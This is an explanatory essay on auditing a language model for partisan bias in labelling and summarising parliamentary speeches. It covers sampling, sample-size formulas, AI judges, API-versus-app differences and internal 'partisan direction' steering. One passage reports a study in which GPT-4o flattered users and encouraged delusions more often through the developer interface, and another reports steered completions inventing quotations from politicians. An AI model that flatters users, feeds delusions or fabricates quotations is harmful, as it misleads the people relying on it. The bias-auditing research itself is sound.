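Suppose a parliament wants a language model to label its speeches as hostile or not hostile to immigration and to publish a summary of every debate. Parties A and B hold nearly all the seats, and each suspects that the model favors the other. The parliament hires researchers to find out before it starts using the model.

### From the claim to the published data

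Before they see any labels, the researchers publish a claim that their results could contradict. The claim names the model version, the prompt and a tolerance, because "the model is unbiased" is too vague. For example, they might claim that the model mislabels the two parties' statements at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart, and that its errors change the gap between the parties' shares of hostile statements by no more than 5 points.

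The researchers then draw 700 statements from each party, 175 on each of four topics, with no more than one from any speech. Sampling by topic matters because parties talk about different things. Suppose the model mislabels 20 percent of statements about immigration and 5 percent of all others, regardless of party. If immigration makes up 60 percent of party A's statements and 20 percent of party B's, the overall error rates are 14 percent for party A and 8 percent for party B. Party A's statements are mislabeled more often because more of them are about immigration, but researchers who had not recorded the topic would look for the cause elsewhere.

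Half of the coders vote for party A and half for party B. The researchers remove speakers' names and parties, and give each statement to one coder from each side. Afterwards the coders guess which party each statement came from. If they usually guess correctly, the masking has failed, and the researchers have to report this.

Recruiting coders from different parties is worth the trouble because coders' politics can affect their labels. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Republicans and Democrats given the same guidelines labeled the same comments on LGBTQ+ news differently, and models trained on one group's labels reproduced that group's tendencies. When coders disagree about a parliamentary speech, researchers auditing a model can therefore keep both labels and calculate the model's errors twice, once against each side's labels. If the model makes more errors on the same party's speeches both times,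 the coders' politics are unlikely to explain the gap.

The model labels every statement using the parliament's own prompt and four paraphrases. The researchers run each prompt with no party name, with the true party and with the other party, producing 21,000 labels that cost little compared with the 2,800 human ones. For each prompt, they report misses and false alarms by party, the resulting gap between the parties in the share of statements labeled hostile, and how many labels changed with the party name.

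To check the summaries, coders list the points in about 130 speeches from each party before they read what the model wrote, then mark which points each summary includes and whether it attributes them to the right speaker. The researchers also have the model summarize the same debates with the party names swapped.

Finally, they publish the statements, both sets of human labels, the model's output and the full configurations, because the parties in this parliament have to be able to check the audit. Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test questions secret because companies could tune their models to them, but here it makes more sense to publish the sample afterwards and draw a new one for the next audit.

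### How many statements the audit needs

The number of statements per party depends on the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, that the audit has to tell apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so an audit of a model with equal error rates would wrongly report a gap one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the audit 80 percent power, meaning that it would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. For error rates of 10 and 15 percent:

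n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 = 682

The audit therefore needs about 680 human-coded statements per party, and collecting 700 allows for a few unusable ones. Detecting smaller gaps requires far more.

| Error rates to tell apart | Statements per party |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 10% and 15% | 682 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,830 |

An audit of 700 statements has only 175 per party on one topic. By the same formula, that is enough to reliably distinguish an error rate of 10 percent from one of about 21 percent or more, but not from anything closer. Comparing sensitivity takes more statements, because only hostile statements count toward it. If a fifth of the statements are hostile, distinguishing a sensitivity of 90 percent from one of 85 percent would take about 3,400 statements per party. Measuring how errors change the gap between the parties' shares of hostile statements takes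 fewer. If the model mislabels about 10 percent of each party's statements, roughly 620 per party are enough to detect a 5-point distortion.

Failing to find a gap between the parties' error rates does not prove that the rates are equal. If the model mislabeled 12.5 percent of each party's 700 statements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would run from −3.5 to +3.5 points, which supports the claim that the gap is below 5 points. If the observed gap were 2 points, the interval would reach 5.5 points, so the audit could not rule out a gap of 5 points or more.

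Swapping party names takes fewer statements because the model labels the same sentence twice. A difficult sentence is difficult under both names, so its difficulty cancels out, and only the labels that change provide information:

n = 7.84 × (share that becomes wrong + share that becomes right − gap²) ÷ gap²

Suppose that naming party B instead of party A turns 6 percent of the labels from right to wrong and 1 percent from wrong to right, which raises the error rate from 10 to 15 percent. Then n = 7.84 × (0.07 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025, or 212 statements in total, compared with 1,364 when the audit uses the two parties' own statements. The sample can be this small because the model makes mostly the same mistakes under both names. If its mistakes under the two names were unrelated, 22 percent of the labels would change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the formula would give 682 again.

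An audit that swaps party names in otherwise identical statements still needs to compare how the model handles each party's own statements, because a model can ignore party names and still misread one party's sarcasm.

### Measuring slant with a model that may be slanted

Paying people to rate the slant of thousands of summaries is expensive, so many audits use AI judges. This risks being circular, because a judge that leans left may rate a mildly left-leaning summary as neutral and a neutral one as right-leaning.

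How serious this is depends on what the audit reports. In the simplest case:

judge's score = slant of the text + lean of the judge

If the judge has the same lean toward every text, the lean cancels out when two texts' scores are compared, but it still distorts the share of texts that the judge calls neutral. An audit that uses such a judge can therefore compare two models fairly well and still be wrong about whether either is neutral.

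In the 2026 audit of Grokipedia and Wikipedia, four judges rated each article on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favor.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 points |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 points |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 points |
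| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 points |

Every judge rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than the other encyclopedia's, so the ranking does not depend on the choice of judge. The size of the gap does depend on it, and Claude alone accounts for more than half of the 9-point average gap. The audit would have found most articles in both encyclopedias biased if Claude had been the only judge, and very few if DeepSeek had been. The four judges gave identical ratings to only 24 percent of the articles, and their alpha was 0.40.

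*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* argues that the bias must be in the articles, because even Grok rated Grokipedia as more biased. Grok's rating makes it unlikely that the ranking comes from judges favoring their own company's text, but it doesn't rule out a lean that all four judges share. Language models learn from Wikipedia, so all four may treat its style as neutral. The judges also saw the politicians' names, and names alone can shift a model's ratings. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet compared the ratings with human ones.

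Texts with a known slant can expose a lean that several judges share. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges from different companies a left-leaning text, a right-leaning one and a balanced one. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average scores were +50, −62 and +16. The scores for the balanced text hardly varied, so adding more judges of this kind would not have moved the average to zero. However, the text itself may have leaned left, since calling it balanced was also a judgment.

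Researchers can use mirrored texts to measure the partisan lean of a model that judges summaries. They write a summary that praises party A and criticizes party B, then swap the party names to make a second version. The model scores both versions, with positive scores favoring party A. An impartial model's two scores should add up to zero. If the scores are +2 and −1, the model's lean is half their sum, or +0.5. This method works only with invented statements that would be equally plausible from either party.

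### How closely AI judges match people

AI judges do well at rating the political slant of television news. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had GPT-4o score segments from six US stations on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) (*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, 2026). Its scores correlated at 0.92 with those of three trained coders, and five models with different political leanings matched the coders about equally well.

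AI judges match human ratings less closely on chatbot answers. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between the average scores of three AI judges and those of three volunteers on 100 answers, taken from the condition where the judges agreed least. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between its judges and one human coder, but 0.92 between the two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The judges' ratings may reflect shared assumptions that the coder did not hold, or a single coder's ratings may be noisy.

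Some of the difference probably comes from the texts. On the television scale, Fox's *Hannity* averaged about 85 and MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* about 30, a gap almost any judge could detect. Chatbot answers, like parliamentary summaries, tend to be much closer to neutral, so small disagreements lower the correlation more.

High average agreement can also hide low agreement on a particular topic. The correlation between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 0.40 on gun control. On climate change, the two models often disagreed about whether an answer that presents the scientific consensus as fact takes a position.

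A model used as a judge can itself be more accurate about one party than the other. When Xia and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 against human labels on 25 news articles and their 75 summaries, it correctly identified the stance toward Democrats 92 percent of the time and the stance toward Republicans 82 percent of the time. The check is too small to show whether these errors contributed to their finding that summaries softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism.

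Expert examples may improve a judge. In a test on identifying poor sources, Goldfarb and colleagues' judge had a chance-corrected agreement with experts of 0.79, compared with 0.03 for a judge that Claude built without expert guidance. That test did not measure slant. In a separate test that did, their judge matched experts better on whether an answer was neutral (an F1 of 0.86) than on which way it leaned (0.79). Goldfarb and colleagues work with Forum AI, a company that builds such judges.

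A judge that agrees with coders or experts may still disagree with voters of either party. In the perceived-slant study, Republicans saw a stronger slant to the left than Democrats did, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A judge that matched the average rater would therefore understate the slant Republicans see and overstate the slant Democrats see. Researchers could test this directly with the public dataset from Stray and colleagues by having a judge predict each side's approval of an answer and comparing its errors for the two sides.

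### Safeguards for AI judges

For the parliament's summaries, the researchers use judges from two companies, neither of which made the model being tested. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, did the same. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, it tested no other Anthropic model, and a model from another company rescored every pair of answers. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT used one judge from OpenAI, but it compared ChatGPT's answers with one another, so a general preference for OpenAI's text would mostly cancel out.

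The judges should not know which model or prompt produced a summary or, where possible, the speakers' parties. Germani and Spitale's experiments support this precaution. According to the University of Zurich, the models rated texts with bias only when the researchers revealed the source or author.

Each judge sees the summaries in random order, in case it favors whichever comes first. The researchers also have each judge score every summary twice. In the first run, −3 means "favors party A" and +3 means "favors party B", and in the second the labels are swapped. If a judge gives a summary +2 in the first run and 0 in the second, it seems to prefer high numbers. Subtracting the second score from the first and halving the result removes that preference and gives a slant of +1 toward party B. The number of points on the scale may also affect the scores. *Change the Number, Change the Answer*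 (2026) examines this effect for ratings of political leaning.

Model judges still need a human check. Researchers ask voters of both parties to rate a random sample of the summaries, then report how well the judges' ratings match each group's. They can also use the voters' ratings to correct the judges' average scores, as with labels. Some measures need no judge, such as the length of each party's section and which party comes first.

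### The consumer product and the developer interface

Most researchers test models through a developer interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and receive the reply. This suits an audit of the parliament's labelling because the parliament's software will use the same interface. A voter instead uses an app, which adds the company's instructions, web search, content filters and often a memory of earlier conversations.

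For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people enter 13 prompts into ChatGPT or Gemini through their own accounts. Tesla appeared in 35 percent of the answers they received to a prompt to name companies, compared with 93 percent of the answers obtained through the developer interface. The prompts were not political, but the results show how poorly the developer interface can represent what users see.

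A model can behave differently through the developer interface than in the app, and the direction of the difference varies. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 long conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the developer interface as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. An auditor therefore cannot apply a standard correction to results from the developer interface. The same interface also produced opposite results two months apart, so auditors must date every run and repeat some runs later.

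According to The Decoder's report on a German study of ChatGPT's news sources, welt.de and bild.de supplied about 13 percent of the references in the web version and 2 percent through the developer interface. The Decoder describes both outlets as conservative, and their owner, Axel Springer, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. An audit through the developer interface would have missed most of these citations. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini moderated sensitive statements more strictly, so such an audit could also underestimate refusals.

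Testing through real users' accounts, as the Princeton researchers did, solves most of these problems but costs much more. Wang and colleagues suggest simulated users as a partial remedy, but when they gave the models invented user profiles, the recommendations varied even more than those for real users. Researchers would first have to adjust the simulation to match real accounts.

### Whether a model's opinions predict its errors

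Giving a model a political opinion questionnaire takes much less work than collecting 2,800 human labels. The widely used Political Compass test, for example, has 62 questions. If a model's answers predicted its labelling errors, the parliament could skip most of the audit.

There is some evidence that a model's political leanings affect its labels. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) told models to adopt political personas and detect hate speech. With Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, left-wing personas were more sensitive to hate against the left, and right-wing personas to hate against the right. Debevc and colleagues found only modest effects of personas, but they cite earlier work by Feng and colleagues (2023) that traced political bias from training data into detectors of hate speech and misinformation.

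Assigning a persona affects a model's output much more than switching between two ordinary models does, but the effect isn't always partisan. With left-wing personas, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged more hate speech, whichever side the speech targeted.

A model's questionnaire answers do not reliably predict how it answers other political questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions, and they generally agreed more with politicians on the left than on the right. When Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, their votes did not show the same leaning. Two models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks more like a bias toward the status quo than a political position.

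A model's labelling errors can also differ by task. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Mistral underestimated opposition to abortion but overestimated hate speech by 32 percentage points. A single left-right score could not predict both errors. It also could not predict the pattern reported in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026), where models translated European Parliament speeches by the traditional left and right better than those by the radical left, the far right and the Greens.

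Debevc and colleagues show that language, wording and answer format shift a model's score on the Political Compass questionnaire, and that random answers average out at the center. A weak model that barely responds to the content of the questions can therefore look centrist. Elbouanani and colleagues add that a short questionnaire has little statistical power and is weak evidence of how a model will perform in practice.

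On this evidence, a model's opinions predict its labelling errors only weakly. A direct test would give many models the same questionnaire and the same human-coded statements, then correlate their questionnaire scores with their error gaps. With only eight models, even a correlation of 0.7 would fall just short of significance at the 5 percent level.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also measure how a model represents partisanship internally. Tam trained a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B, which represents a tweet as 4,096 numbers after each of its 32 layers of processing. At each layer, the classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers that is high for Republican tweets and low for Democratic ones, and the weights define a "partisan direction". The sum separated the parties little better than chance in the first few layers, but well and consistently from about the 14th layer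 on.

Tam then shifted the model along this direction at layer 18 while it completed 150 prompts. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for equitable healthcare after a shift to the left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a shift to the right, so the direction influences what the model writes. Some completions also contained invented quotations attributed to real politicians, which would be a serious form of hallucination bias in a parliamentary summary.

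Removing the direction did not reliably make the model neutral. The model then described Bernie Sanders plainly, but it still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument. Partisan information may be spread across several directions, or later layers may restore it.

The parliament's researchers could use this method to test whether masking works. If the model's internal numbers still separate party A's statements from party B's after the researchers remove every name, the model could still be using party to choose labels. They could then shift those numbers along the party direction while the model labels a statement, such as the one about foreign nurses, and see whether the label changes. Tam's experiments changed generated text, not labels, so they do not show that the shift would change a label.

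The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies do not usually provide for their leading models. Even with that access, the parliament would need the human-coded statements, because a partisan direction does not show how often the model mislabels each party's statements.
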